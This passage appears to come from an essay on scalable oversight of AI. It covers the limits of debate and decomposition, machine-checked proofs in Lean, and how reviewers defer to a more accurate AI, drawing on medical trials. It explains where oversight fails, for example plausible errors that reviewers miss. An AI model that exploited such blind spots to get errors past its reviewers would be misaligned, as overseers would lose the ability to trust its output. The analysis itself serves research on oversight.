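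Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or decomposition will be enough for research on AI safety. They accept that an AI can break a safety assessment into parts, but some parts will still be matters of judgement. One might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the behaviour of the next real one. Experts can disagree about that, whereas existing methods assume that a single person can answer each part clearly and correctly. Decomposition still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers say it is an open question how often that is true.

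Their other objection is to how debate recombines the answers. Debate typically treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings, whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can be related even if no two of them are. For example, when two coins are tossed, whether the first lands heads, whether the second does and whether they match are unrelated in pairs, yet any two of these facts determine the third. If each reviewer sees only one part of an assessment, none of them can notice such a pattern.

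Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an AI could reduce the evidence people have to combine by designing a small number of new studies that capture what the larger body of research found. Researchers could test these new studies by seeing whether another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. If the AI just picked out the few most important existing studies, the assessment would depend on its judgement of which studies mattered.

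These objections are arguments, not experimental results. They apply less to a single radiology report, whose parts are often measurements and comparisons that a radiologist can check.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument, written in a formal language such as Lean, only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In the selection model, its chance of catching an invalid step is 100%, however reasonable the step looks. Training an AI against the checker therefore doesn't favour better-disguised invalid steps.

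In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* A plus sign in place of a minus sign is a plausible error because the line still looks like mathematics and everything after it may follow correctly. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Finding such mistakes in the other 400 or so depended on human readers or less reliable software.

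A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which include zero but no negatives. A theorem that uses this subtraction by mistake may look right and have a valid proof, yet differ from the original problem. People still have to check the definitions and the final statement. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but a plausible error in either would invalidate the result.

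Most medical work has no formal statement to prove. A program can confirm that a drug dose is within the permitted range for a patient's weight, or that a report names the same side of the body as the scan request. It can't prove that a shadow is a tumour or that a treatment is worth its side effects.

Research that seems easy to check can also depend on judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that searches for bad behaviour in another model. A computer can confirm that the AI's code runs. But someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to design the test and how to interpret the result, and a formal proof would not show that those choices were good.

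### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

Most of the medical experiments involved people who could have done the task themselves. The radiologists in Milan scored most mammograms correctly when working alone, but still accepted many wrong scores. Reviewers of a more capable AI would have the same tendencies and would also lack some of the knowledge needed to recognise its errors, so there is little reason to expect them to do better.

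Judging first becomes less useful as the gap in accuracy between the AI and the reviewer grows. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer never makes the same mistake as the AI. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the two disagree in about 15% of cases, and the AI is wrong in about a third of those. If the reviewer is right only 20% of the time, they disagree in 81% of cases, and the AI is wrong in one in 16 of those. The reviewer would soon learn, usually correctly, to treat disagreement as a sign of her own mistake.

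In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who worked with the AI scored no higher than the AI alone, so on average their review did not improve its answers. They may still have caught some of its errors while introducing others.

Critics and proof checkers are more likely to remain useful because they depend less on the reviewer's ability. A critic can point to a specific contradiction that a less knowledgeable person can confirm. But this works only for errors that leave evidence the person can understand, and the omissions in Litvak's papers left very little such evidence.

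Researchers could test these methods in medicine before they need them for more capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments on tasks that experts can judge reliably but non-experts cannot, with the non-expert standing in for a human who supervises a superior AI. Primary care physicians reviewing an AI's skin diagnoses would fit, because dermatologists and biopsies can supply the right answers. Researchers could give some physicians a critic, have others judge a debate, and compare how often each group catches believable and absurd errors. They could not include errors that neither experts nor later tests would detect, because they would have no way to mark the answers.
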